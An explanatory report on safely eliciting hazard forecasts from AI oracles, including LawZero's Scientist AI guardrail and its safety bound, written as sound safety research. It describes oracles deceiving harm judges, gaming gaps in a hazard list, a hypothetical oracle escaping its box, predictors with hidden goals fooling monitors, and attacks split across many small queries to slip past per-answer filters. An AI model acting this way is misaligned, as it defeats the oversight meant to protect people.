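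Bengio and colleagues ban training signals based on consequences, which would rule out the judge. Under this ban, training may not reward a predictor even for preferring outcomes in which the harmful event doesn't happen. They argue that a preference for avoiding harm is still a preference about the future, and a system with such a preference can gain by steering events.

### Who decides what counts as harm

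Every penalty discussed so far requires someone to put a number on harm. The same need arises when a question has several valid answers and people want the oracle to give the best one. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* gives the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent.

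If the bank is sound, the forecast of 10% is best because it makes a run unlikely. But if the bank is insolvent, a reassuring forecast leads depositors to leave their money in the bank, where they will lose it, and a run now may do less damage than a larger collapse next year. An oracle instructed to prefer the less harmful forecast has to compare these losses and decide how much each person's loss counts.

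A better scoring rule can't make this choice. The same paper shows that for yes-or-no questions, if the forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule can bring the highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one, though no rule can do this for questions with more than two outcomes. Even where such a rule exists, it measures accuracy, not which of several self-consistent forecasts would be best for the depositors. The paper suggests that a very capable oracle ideally wouldn't think about how to influence the world at all. It also mentions an alternative, an oracle that picks good self-consistent forecasts over bad ones.

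Rubi and Johannes prefer the first of these because choosing the forecast that is better for humanity requires specifying what "better" means. An AI that acted directly in the world would need the same specification, and people turned to oracles partly to avoid writing it. Rubi and Johannes think getting an oracle to use its influence for good is the same problem as aligning any other powerful AI.

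Yudkowsky (2008), an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had made a similar argument in *Dreams of Friendliness*. He asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers and cares about them as its users do, so that it would warn them before they lost something of value. If it does, it already has the values that the oracle design was supposed to make unnecessary, and it is hard to see why it should wait for people to ask the right questions. If it doesn't, it is a powerful search process that doesn't take into account what people would want to avoid.

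The argument proves less about hazards than it seems to. Withholding every answer that people would come to regret would require a nearly full account of human values, but withholding the genetic sequences of deadly pathogens and working attacks on current ciphers would require much less. People can agree to withhold these even if they disagree about how to weigh a bank's depositors against its shareholders.

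A short list of hazards becomes unreliable, however, when it is part of the reward. Yudkowsky warns that a superintelligence will look for routes to its goal that its designers did not have in mind. An oracle that loses points for publishing a pathogen's sequence but earns points for accuracy scores highest with an answer that conveys the sequence without meeting the list's definition. The reward therefore encourages the oracle to find gaps in the list.

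Rubi and Johannes also give a reason to worry less about self-consistent forecasts. Such a forecast usually has to predict an outcome acceptable to the people who act on it, because people won't take an action they expect to end badly for them, and the forecast will then be wrong. The exceptions are actions that make sense for each person but not for everyone together, such as joining a bank run or selling shares after reading that prices will fall. The argument doesn't apply to a poisoner who asks for a recipe, since the outcome looks good to the poisoner and bad to somebody else.

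#### Penalising any effect at all

Designers might try to avoid defining harm by penalising all change. Armstrong explored this in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a 2012 post that uses an early form of erasure. An AI produces an output, which a random event occasionally deletes. The AI estimates what the future looks like if the output gets through and if it doesn't, and is penalised for the difference. No two futures match in every detail, so Armstrong suggests comparing them on a huge number of measurements, from every country's economic output to the ticket prices of travelling circuses.

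Yudkowsky objected in the comments that an AI with a huge penalty attached to the state of the world has a reason to exert a great deal of power over the world. In his example, an oracle correctly answers "yes" when asked whether a computer program will ever stop. The word makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. To return the world to what it would have been, the oracle breaks out and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane.

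Another commenter replied that the penalty depends on what the AI expects. Since it can't foresee what a sneeze will do to the weather, its two estimates of the future hardly differ and it has nothing to correct. It can also always do nothing, so if its task is worth at most 1 point, it will never choose a plan with an expected penalty above 1 point. This reply works well for sneezes but less well for effects that an oracle can foresee, which are the ones that make its answers useful. A correct diagnosis that saves a patient changes the future more than one that the doctor ignores, so a penalty on all change would favour the ignored diagnosis.

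Telling welcome changes from unwelcome ones again requires a judgment about values. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, the researcher Victoria Krakovna said she thought it was probably impossible to build a measure of impact that is both useful and independent of human values, a point she credited to another researcher, Rohin Shah.

### Rewarding an oracle, asking it and overruling it

The argument so far concerns what an oracle earns for its answers. The oracle can still forecast an answer's effects, and somebody else can act on the forecast. For example, a newspaper editor who reads the oracle's estimates of how likely a bank run is after each possible announcement can decide to print nothing. The editor has a stake in the consequences, but the oracle doesn't gain one as long as the editor's decision never affects its reward.

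Research on forecasting already separates these roles. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) describes a scheme in which the forecaster reports what would happen after each possible action, somebody takes one of the actions, and the forecast for that action is scored against what followed. The score rewards accuracy, regardless of whether the consequences are good. A capable forecaster might still gain by steering people towards the actions whose results are easiest to predict, and the choice of scoring method has to address this possibility.

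The premise that the reward never favours safe answers is also false for some questions. It holds when Alice asks how to break the cipher. She could instead ask what a careful committee of cryptographers would publish about the cipher after a month's work if nobody saw the oracle's answer. If the committee would keep the method secret, a discreet answer would be the accurate one, and the ordinary reward would favour it. This caution is only as good as the committee's judgement, because the oracle merely predicts what the committee would publish. The answer would be no safer if the committee didn't recognise the danger.

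A reward can make an oracle avoid hazardous answers for the sake of avoiding harm only if the reward depends on what readers do or on what a judge of harm believes. In either case, a capable oracle has something to gain by deceiving someone. This limit holds no matter how mild the penalty is or how well-meaning the definition of harm, and it is most severe when erasures are rare, which is when the counterfactual oracle is most useful.

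An editor still needs a definition of harm, just as a reward does. The problem is easier outside the reward, because the oracle no longer gains by finding gaps in the definition. Bengio and colleagues leave the definition to human designers and call it a very difficult question, which they don't resolve. They write that a definition able to withstand optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that the definition in their system can be imperfect because it affects only the check on released answers and their analysis of the system. An imperfect check will still let some hazards through and block some harmless answers.

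## Getting hazard forecasts from an indifferent oracle

Whoever decides which texts to release still needs a forecast of the harm. Operators can get one by treating hazard as a separate question. They take a text that is still in the box, such as a method for breaking a cipher, and ask an oracle how likely it is that a specified harm, H, would follow within a year if they released it. H must be something a machine can check, such as thefts from banks that use the cipher. The oracle answers with a probability, here called the verdict. It is rewarded only for accuracy and not penalised for harm, so its reward doesn't trade accuracy against caution.

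One oracle should write the text and a different one should forecast its effects, because an oracle that did both would score best by writing texts whose effects were easy to predict.

### Warnings that people heed

An oracle scored after people have read its verdict loses points whenever a warning works. Suppose that releasing a text would lead to harm with probability 0.9, that withholding it would lead to none, and that the operators withhold any text with a verdict above 0.5. (These numbers, and those in later examples that name no source, are this report's own.)

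No verdict is self-consistent, because a verdict of 0.5 or less leads to release and a 0.9 chance of harm, while any higher verdict leads to no harm. The table shows the average squared-error penalty for four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | What the operators do | Chance of harm | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Release | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | Release | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| 0.51 | Withhold | 0 | 0.26 |
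| 0.9 | Withhold | 0 | 0.81 |

A warning of *p* receives a penalty of *p*², which is more than the 0.25 penalty for announcing 0.5 whenever *p* is above 0.5. The oracle therefore minimizes its penalty by announcing 0.5, and the operators release the text. The honest forecast of 0.9 has the highest penalty in the table.

A stricter threshold produces the opposite error. Suppose the operators withhold anything above 0.1 and the oracle gives verdicts to two decimal places. A verdict of 0.11 then carries a penalty of 0.0121 for any text, because the operators withhold it and nothing happens. An honest verdict on a text with a 2% risk carries an expected penalty of 0.0196, so the oracle does better by announcing 0.11. That is also its best verdict on the text with a 90% risk, so the operators can't tell the two apart.

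*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives a similar example. Policymakers impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half, and distancing prevents the cases, so no forecast can be right. The paper calls this the prophet's dilemma.

The paper's solution is the scheme mentioned earlier, in which the oracle makes a separate forecast for each action. The correct pair here is 0.9 for release and 0 for withholding, but scoring checks only the forecast for the action that the operators take. If the oracle answers honestly about a text with a 2% risk, the operators release it and the average penalty is 0.0196. If it answers 0.6 for release and 0 for withholding, they withhold the text, no harm follows, and there is no penalty. The oracle can forecast a high risk for every text in this way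 without any outcome contradicting it. The paper's example is a forecaster that predicts a terrible jam on one road so that drivers take another, where traffic is easier to predict.

One known way to get honest forecasts is to act against them occasionally. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2023) discusses markets that pay experts to forecast the results of each option open to a decision-maker. To keep the forecasts honest, the decision-maker must give every option some chance of being chosen, including those that look worst. For a hazard, that means sometimes releasing a text despite a warning. If such releases are very rare, the experts' rewards vary widely and the decision-maker risks large losses.

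A counterfactual oracle can give the honest verdict. It earns reward only in episodes where its verdict is erased before anyone reads it, so in those episodes its warning can't prevent the harm. If the operators release the text in those episodes, harm follows nine times in ten, and the oracle earns the most reward by giving a 0.9 probability of harm. In all other episodes, the operators read the 0.9 and withhold the text, so no harm follows.

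The published verdict is then wrong about the actual world, which is what the operators want from a warning. Holtman writes that when people ask an oracle about future risks, they want "predictions which will turn into self-negating prophecies". *Performative Prediction* (2023) points out that traffic predictions can already negate themselves. Heitzig objected that a forecast for the unread world describes the wrong world, but that matters much less here, because operators deciding whether to release a text need to know what would happen if they released it without a warning. The forecast doesn't match that case exactly, since readers may trust a text more if they know it has passed a screening.

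### What happens to the text after an erasure

The verdict of 0.9 was correct only because the operators released the text whenever erasure hid the verdict, a default they have to choose in advance. As with the medical treatments that Armstrong and O'Rourke discuss, scoring requires a real test, which here means releasing the text.

The cautious default is to withhold the text, but then no harm ever follows, so every label is "no harm" and the best verdict on every text is 0. An oracle trained this way is worse than none, because operators who trusted it would release the cipher attack.

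After an erasure, the operators could also fall back on their own judgement, as they would without an oracle. Suppose they would catch 80% of texts as dangerous as this one. The chance that the text gets past them and then does harm is 0.2 × 0.9, so the accurate verdict is 0.18. When they do read the verdict, 0.18 is below their threshold, so they release the text unless they also check it themselves. A hazard they would always catch gets a verdict of 0. The oracle would therefore fail to warn them about the hazards they could have spotted, and they might stop looking because they have an oracle. Asking a second oracle after an erasure lowers the first one's verdicts in the same way.

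The operators must therefore release each text by default, whatever it contains. After an erasure, they could release only a random half of the texts and score the oracle on those, but they would get half as many labels. Human reviewers can still help if they check every text before anyone asks the oracle about it. The texts they reject never reach the oracle, so the screening doesn't depend on whether the verdict is later erased.

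Learning theorists call this kind of problem apple tasting, because a buyer finds out whether an apple is good only by eating it. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, study a buyer who can choose which apple to consider next. Eating a bad apple and refusing a good one both count as mistakes. Even when some rule from a known set sorts the apples perfectly, the number of mistakes the best buyer must expect depends on the set. For some sets it stays fixed however many apples there are, for others it grows roughly with the square root of their number, and for the most varied sets it grows in proportion to their number. Their theory gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but a single hazardous release can be worse than thousands of unnecessary refusals, so even a small fixed number of mistakes may be too many.

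### The cost of a label

Suppose that erasure hides 1% of verdicts and that 0.5% of the texts are harmful. After 10,000 questions the oracle has about 100 labels, of which an average of 0.5 are for harmful texts. There is a 61% chance that all 100 texts were harmless, in which case an oracle that always answered 0 would have a perfect record. To collect 20 harmful examples, the operators need about 4,000 labels, or about 400,000 questions.

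More frequent erasures would shorten the wait without reducing the harm, because every harmful label comes from a harmful release. With 10% of verdicts erased, 40,000 questions would be enough, but 20 harmful texts would still reach the public. Reviewing texts first doesn't change this one-to-one ratio. If reviewers removed four harmful texts in five before the oracle saw them, collecting 20 harmful examples would take about 2 million questions.

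For moderate harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, this may be a good trade. About 2,000 of every 400,000 texts are harmful. A perfect oracle could stop 1,980 of them, and the other 20 would be released after erasures. The operators could stop those 20 too by ending the erasures once the oracle seemed good enough, but the oracle would then stop learning, and they would lose Christiano's assurance that the scored cases resemble the unscored ones. Twenty examples are also very few for an oracle that has to recognise hazards as different as a poison and a bank run.

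The labels also arrive only after the harm has had time to appear, which could take a year. The operators must then work out whether the text caused the harm. Banks that use the cipher might have lost money anyway, so the operators must compare the forecast with what would happen if the text were never released.

The trade-off fails when a single release could be catastrophic. Suppose one text in a million would cause a catastrophe, and the operators ask 10 million questions with an erasure rate of 1%. About ten of the texts are catastrophic, and there is a 9.6% chance that at least one of them is released after an erasure. If one is released, the label arrives too late to prevent the harm, and there may be nobody left to use it. If none is, the oracle has never been scored on a catastrophic text, so its verdicts on those ten remain uncorrected.

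Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, find this problem throughout learning theory. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees essentially try every possible behaviour and assume that people can recover from any mistake. They also note that people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. A text with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe therefore gets the same label as a harmless text nine times in ten.

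The alternative is to find labels that don't require anyone to release a dangerous text.

### Records of past releases

Every text published before the oracle existed was released without its verdict, so records of these texts and their effects describe the world that a counterfactual oracle has to forecast. Using these records exposes nobody to new danger.

The main weakness of these records is that people chose what to publish. Editors, officials and scientists held back many of the texts that worried them most, so the records don't show what effects those texts would have had. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, 2018) argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even when the records include everything that influenced the decisions.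 If nobody has ever published a certain kind of text, giving more weight to other texts can't supply the missing outcomes.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, show that missing labels can make a model badly wrong. In their simplest example, every loan applicant would repay, but the lender's model accepts only one group, a tenth of the applicants. Retraining on the repayments the lender sees pushes the model's only parameter to its limit, making the model as confident as possible about the accepted group and as pessimistic as possible about everyone else. The forecasts don't influence anyone's behaviour in this example, so the error comes entirely from the missing labels for rejected applicants. An oracle trained on published texts would probably err in the other direction, underestimating harm, because nearly all the texts in its records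 did no harm.

Valdrighi and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. They assume only that the probability of a missing outcome lies within some known range, and they train the model against the worst case in that range. They prove that each round of training then stays within a limited distance of what full data would have given, and that this limit shrinks as more outcomes become visible and the ranges narrow. In a lending simulation, the method nearly matched a model trained on every outcome. Lenders can narrow the range for a rejected applicant by looking at similar applicants they accepted. But for a new kind of attack on a cipher, the only defensible range might be 0 to 1, and the remedy would then add little.

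Successful precautions also distort the records, as in the pre-eclampsia example. The survey *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same effect in a model that predicts hospital readmissions. Similarly, a published flaw that engineers repaired just in time is recorded as harmless.

*Price as Focal Point* (2026), a paper on prediction markets, explains why ordinary records can't settle such cases. If a market gives an outcome an 85% chance and the opposite happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or it may have made one side complacent and the other more determined. To tell which, we would need to know what would have happened without the forecast, and observational data don't show that. Random erasure provides that comparison, so operators who rely on old records give up the main advantage of the counterfactual design.

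The records also contain no case in which the oracle's own forecast affected the outcome. Rubi and Johannes conclude that it's unclear what an oracle trained on these records will do once its forecasts have effects. It might forecast what would happen without its verdict, which is what operators need, or what will happen once they read it. In the second case, the accurate verdict on an obvious hazard is again close to zero.

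### Small trials

Operators could release a text to a small group, or try it out where mistakes can be undone. They could run the cipher attack on an isolated network and know within an afternoon whether it works. When harm comes directly from following the text, as with a faulty repair manual, they may learn nearly as much from a trial as from a full release.

But many hazards depend on who reads the text. Suppose one reader in a million would use it to kill people. A trial with 1,000 readers has about a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while publication to 10 million readers would reach about ten. If the operators choose trial readers they trust, the chance is even smaller. A small trial also can't reveal harms that require many readers. A hundred depositors who read that their bank is weak won't cause a run, but a million might. Finally, the trial stays small only if its readers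 don't share the text.

Plaut and colleagues make a similar point about training a system entirely in a laboratory where mistakes are recoverable. They argue that a sufficiently general system will inevitably meet new situations in use, and that machine-learning models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. Testing on an isolated network can show that an attack works, but not how much damage it would do outside, so the operators still need a forecast of that damage.

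### Expert judgement in place of observed harm

After an erasure, a panel of experts could read the text inside the box and decide whether releasing it would be harmful. Their decision becomes the label, and the text stays in the box. As with any label, the experts must not see the verdict before they decide.

Wang and Pfeiffer use a similar substitute so that decision-makers never have to act against a forecast. In their main version, the decision-maker has their own evidence about the outcome. The experts forecast what that evidence shows and are scored on it, whichever option the decision-maker chooses. In their simulations, the evidence is right two times in three.

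If the panel were right two-thirds of the time on harmful and harmless texts alike, a text with a 90% chance of doing harm would have a 63% chance of a "harmful" finding (0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3), and a harmless text would have a 33% chance. Operators who knew the panel's error rate could convert a forecast of its finding into a probability of harm. This assumes that the error rate is the same for every text. If a new kind of attack fooled the panel nine times in ten, the accurate forecast of a "harmful" finding would be 0.1, which the operators would take as a sign that the text was safe.

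Experts also disagree about what counts as dangerous. *Why EA biosecurity epistemics are whack*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that even senior biosecurity professionals may set different thresholds for an information hazard. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' decisions to fill in unobserved outcomes where those decisions are consistent. Relying on agreement would filter out individual quirks, but it can't reveal an error that every expert shares.

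Experts' time is also limited, so the oracle needs to learn from a modest number of findings. Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do instead of experimenting. They prove that, in the worst case, a learner that asks less and less often will almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would always have avoided one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that ordinary methods can learn, both the extra risk and the rate of asking can shrink towards zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) reports a similar result for a learner that asks for help whenever a situation is unfamiliar.

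Both results assume that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. This seems reasonable for a robot that moves a few centimetres, but less so for texts. Two recipes might differ only in one temperature, with one producing a useless sludge and the other a nerve agent. The assumption could still hold if the oracle measured similarity by what a text enables people to do, but measuring that is most of the problem of forecasting hazards.

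### Reasoning from causes

An oracle might also forecast a harm without having seen an example of it. Engineers can predict that a bridge will collapse under a given load without building it. An oracle that understood how people make pathogens, how many laboratories could follow a protocol and how quickly a disease spreads could predict what would happen if someone published the protocol. Yoshua Bengio of LawZero explains in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that a good causal model can cover a vast range of interventions, including ones that nobody has tried.

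Bengio proposes that people describe the harms they care about in ordinary language. He opposes having them label examples of harm, because a model could too easily fit the examples without learning the concept. The proposed system considers every plausible interpretation of the description and every explanation of the world that fits the data. It rejects an action if any sufficiently plausible explanation predicts major harm.

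Suppose three explanations fit the data, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, and the chance of harm from a text is 0.01 under the first, 0.05 under the second and 0.95 under the third. The weighted average chance of harm is about 0.03. Bengio's test instead multiplies each explanation's probability by the chance of harm under it, which gives 0.009, 0.004 and 0.019. If the limit is 0.01, the third explanation is enough to block the text.

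The test fails if the system does not generate the third explanation. The other two would then have probabilities of about 0.92 and 0.08, their products would be about 0.009 and 0.004, and the text would pass. Bengio regards missing explanations as the most serious danger because they lead to confident errors about harm, whereas including a false explanation only makes the system too cautious. Missing explanations are also hard to detect, since a system that draws explanations from its own model will almost never draw one to which the model assigns almost no probability.

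As a safeguard, Bengio suggests making sure that the system considers every theory in the human literature. It could then predict any harm that a person could have worked out from a plausible published theory, which would be a substantial improvement on a panel of a few experts. The safeguard is weakest against text that is dangerous for reasons nobody has yet discovered, which is the kind that an oracle far more capable than its operators is most likely to produce.

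Causal reasoning also needs enough evidence to choose between explanations, and observation alone may not provide it. Bengio notes that even unlimited observational data can fit several causal models that predict different effects from the same intervention. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether a predictor's finite data are enough to recognise the relevant hazards. Their safety theorem compares the predictor with the best forecast the data support, not with what would happen. A dangerous text could therefore pass screening, even with an honest and well-reasoned forecast, if nothing in the data pointed to the danger. The danger would then become apparent only when the released text caused harm.

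## A separate filter around a disinterested predictor

LawZero's Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to combine an oracle whose answers are not chosen for their effects with a filter that withholds hazardous ones. Bengio and colleagues published the design and a safety argument for it in mid-2026. A single trained network, the predictor, supplies every probability. Ordinary program code around it, the scaffold, controls which answers are released. Before releasing an answer, the scaffold runs a check called the guardrail, which queries the predictor for the probability that the answer will cause harm.

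In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio explained why the checker has to be both capable and honest. AI companies already attach monitors to their models. Some are small classifiers, which a cleverer model can fool, and others are full-size language models, which may be no more trustworthy than the model they watch.

Using the same network in both roles has a further advantage when the danger comes from the information in an answer. If the network can't predict that a recipe for a poison works, it will underestimate the harm of answering a question about the recipe, but its answer won't reveal that the recipe works either. The advantage disappears if the network can predict that the recipe works but is wrong about who will use it.

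### What the predictor learns

The predictor takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. It trains on the same kind of text as language models, but engineers rewrite the text first, a step called contextualization. "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain website made this claim on a certain date. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven results enter the data as plain facts.

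Ordinary language models learn to continue a text as its author would, and Bengio and colleagues think that the models also acquire the authors' drives, including self-preservation. The disinterested predictor instead has to explain why somebody wrote a sentence, and it must always consider the explanation that the sentence is true. A companion component, the Explainer, proposes other explanations in ordinary language, and the predictor assigns each a probability.

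Operators can therefore ask about harm in two different ways. They can ask what a safety officer would say about releasing a text, and the predictor will forecast an opinion. Or they can ask, in the form reserved for facts, whether people will come to harm, and the predictor should give its own estimate. The second kind of question works only if the words keep their ordinary meaning when they describe things that nobody has observed. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, said that he couldn't completely rule out a drift in meaning, and suggested tests to detect it. (ELK, "eliciting latent knowledge", is the problem of getting a model to report what it actually believes.)

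The guardrail also needs forecasts of the effects of released answers, which the records don't contain. Bengio and colleagues require engineers to devote a minimum share of training to questions about harm. They suggest setting up toy situations in which a forecast changes an outcome and adding the results to the data. The predictor must also explain future events by the same causal mechanisms that explain past ones. If this works, it avoids the labelling cost described in the previous section. But these toy situations are very different from a million people reading how to break a cipher.

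### The guardrail rule

The designers begin by describing a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. When the scaffold has a candidate answer *q*, it asks the predictor for the probability of H if it releases *q* and for the probability of H if it releases nothing. It then compares the two on a log-odds scale. The odds of an event with probability *p* are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds, written logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. Writing Q for the predictor's probability and *c* for the context, which may include earlier answers, the rise in risk is

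Δ = logit Q(H | *c*, do(release *q*)) − logit Q(H | *c*, do(abstain))

A negative result counts as zero. If Δ is at least as large as a threshold α, the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction". Otherwise it releases *q*.

Suppose that releasing an answer would raise the probability of H from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000. The log-odds go from −9.21 to −8.80, a rise of 0.41, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 withholds the answer. The threshold allows the odds to grow by up to about 22%, whatever they were to begin with. In absolute terms, it is very strict about rare harms and fairly lax about likely ones:

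| Probability of H if the scaffold abstains | Highest probability that a threshold of 0.2 allows |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.22 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 1.22% |
| 30% | 34.4% |
| 50% | 55.0% |

To keep the log-odds finite, Bengio and colleagues replace any probability below a small floor with the floor itself, so the filter ignores increases that stay below it. If the floor is one in a million, a rise from one in a billion to nine in ten million counts as no rise. A million independent releases, each at the higher probability, would bring the chance of the event to about 59%, so the designers would need a very low floor for catastrophes.

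LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* applies the rule to a hazardous truth. A user submits the statement that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor gives it a probability of 55%. The predictor then estimates a 30% chance that releasing that number would lead to harm, and the scaffold returns "noprediction". The example doesn't give the probability of harm after an abstention, but if it were 1%, the rise would be about 3.7, far above any sensible threshold. The user already had the recipe, so the hazardous information was the probability that it would work.

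When several self-consistent forecasts are available, as with the bank run, the scaffold may also choose the one with the lowest predicted probability of H, if its selection rule is explicit and open to audit. When none is available, it can pick the forecast closest to being self-consistent. The preference then comes from the people who write the rule, not from the predictor.

Bengio and colleagues call the guarded system "intentionally consequence-sensitive". They say this doesn't contradict the predictor's indifference, because the guardrail belongs to the scaffold and applies an explicit criterion from outside the predictor. Consequence-invariant training never rewards or selects a predictor for the effects of its answers, and it fixes the predictor's parameters before the scaffold uses them. If the predictor forecasts a 30% chance of harm, the scaffold blocks the answer, but the predictor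 gains nothing whether the answer is blocked or released. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the guardrail is "a kind of agentic thing" because it makes a decision, but that its only goal is to avoid dangerous actions.

### Many small releases

A hundred answers could each raise the log-odds of H by 0.05, and each would pass a threshold of 0.2. If the rises add up, they total 5, which multiplies the odds of harm by *e*⁵, or about 148. A risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1.5%. Somebody might deliberately work out an attack this way, through a hundred narrow questions.

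Including the earlier answers in the context doesn't solve this. The guardrail compares releasing the next answer with withholding it, given that the earlier answers are already out, so the baseline rises with every release and the next answer still appears to add little.

Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit, A_safe, on the whole deployment. It applies to the difference between the log-odds of H under the guarded system and under a system that abstains on every question. If A_safe is 1, the hundred answers together reach five times this limit, although each was well within the limit for a single answer.

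The scaffold automatically checks each answer against the limit for single answers, but the rule does not enforce the cumulative limit. Bengio and colleagues say that anyone deploying the system must establish how the rises combine, and suggest dividing the overall allowance among the releases. An allowance of 1 divided evenly among a hundred answers gives each 0.01. Divided among a million, it gives each a millionth, and no forecaster could reliably detect a rise that small. The scaffold would have to abstain on nearly everything or accept forecast errors far larger than the limit. They also mention resetting the allowance for each episode or keeping a running account, but leave these options to future work.

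The rises may not simply add up, either, because two halves of a recipe can each be harmless alone and deadly together. If the context includes the first half, the guardrail can block the second as dangerous. But the predictor keeps no memory between questions, so the scaffold has to supply the history. If two people with separate accounts each ask for one half, the scaffold has to link their requests.

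### The safety bound

The main theorem concerns a predictor whose training has failed. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if the guarded system built on it would raise the log-odds of H by more than A_safe compared with always abstaining. They measure this rise under the Bayesian posterior, the ideal forecast that training aims at. The guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous predictor typically gets past it by underestimating harm.

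Training measures how far a predictor is from the posterior by a number called the loss. The proof sorts all possible predictors into narrow bands of similar loss and uses two quantities:

- R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's parameters are random.
- C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band.

At every step of training,

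P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

Within each band, the share of dangerous predictors is at most C × R. The overall probability is an average over the bands, so it is also at most C × R, whichever bands training passes through. For example, if no band starts with more than one dangerous predictor in a billion and training multiplies that share by at most a thousand, the chance of ending up with a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

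The hard part is showing that C and R are small, and neither can be computed in practice. Bengio and colleagues propose trying to refute a claim about R by training many predictors, looking for dangerous ones with similar loss, and rejecting the claim if the search finds many. Finding none wouldn't prove the claim, because the search might have missed them.

#### Does training favour dangerous predictors?

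The argument that C is small depends on consequence-invariant training. This training doesn't reward predictors for causing H, so any concentration on predictors that cause H must come from an accidental correlation with something that training does reward, such as accuracy.

*Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the correlation might not be accidental. A commenter objected that engineers make predictors by fitting them to past observations, not by trapping an agent in a box and asking it for forecasts. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses its outputs for their results, because such systems are general and generality helps prediction. If so, training for accuracy alone could raise C.

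Bengio and colleagues answer that the bound is the same whether harmful errors come from a hidden goal-seeker or from ordinary inaccuracy. To cause H, the predictor must still underestimate harm on the relevant questions, and training penalises those errors. The strength of this answer depends on how much the errors raise the training loss. A predictor could be accurate on billions of questions and wrong on a few thousand about harm, and its overall loss would barely rise. This is one reason the minimum share of training on harm questions matters.

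#### How rare are dangerous predictors?

The case for a small R is a counting argument, which Bengio illustrated with Go in his 2025 talk. If about one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs about a hundred good moves to beat a strong opponent, random play wins with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The 2026 paper imagines the predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to many initially healthy users. Causing H would take many turns of gradual influence on each user, and the guardrail would have to misjudge every critical turn as safe. With 100 critical turns for each of 100 users, it would have to make 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

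That number is so small almost entirely because it treats the errors as independent. Suppose that one predictor in ten million has failed to grasp how slow emotional manipulation works. It would make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and the share of dangerous predictors would be at least 10⁻⁷. That is still small, but it is vastly larger than 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰, and a moderate C could make it worrying. Bengio and colleagues state that the figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. In an appendix, they also concede that dangerous predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors lie along directions in which a predictor can vary widely without much change in its loss, such as a shared blind spot that the training questions seldom test.

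Readers who doubt that C is small can use a simpler result. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the posterior, so the guarded system approaches one guarded by the posterior. This result doesn't depend on C or R, but it covers only the end of training. Like the main argument, it also requires that a system guarded by the posterior stay within A_safe. The example of the hundred small releases shows that the rule for single answers doesn't guarantee this, even when every forecast is perfect.

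### What protects against a true but dangerous answer

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, presents the work as a formal case that rests on assumptions and addresses the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It says the case doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agentic systems built on the predictor. The toxin question is a case of misuse, so although the guardrail is meant to block the answer, the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

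The chatbot causes its harm only if the guardrail makes all 10,000 errors, whereas a single error may be enough with hazardous information. Suppose there are 1,000 questions whose true answers would each enable a disaster, and that 1% of predictors underestimate the harm on any given one. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that get at least one wrong is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. R is then close to 1, and the bound gives no protection. Bengio and colleagues therefore limit their argument to harms that require many errors or very large ones.

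Protection against any one hazardous answer depends on the accuracy of a single harm forecast, which is limited by the data behind it. LawZero's design adds a reason to think the forecast will be honest, because nothing in training rewards the predictor for hiding or inventing a hazard.

#### The definition of harm

People still have to decide what H covers. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that nobody has a mathematical formula for harm in matters involving people and society, so the predictor has to work from a description that can be read in more than one way. Suppose it gives an 80% chance to a reading of H under which releasing an answer does no harm, and a 20% chance to one under which the answer causes harm half the time. Its estimate of the risk is then 10%, which is enough to block the answer if the limit is 1 in 10,000. Vague wording therefore makes the guardrail more cautious, so it blocks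 some harmless answers.

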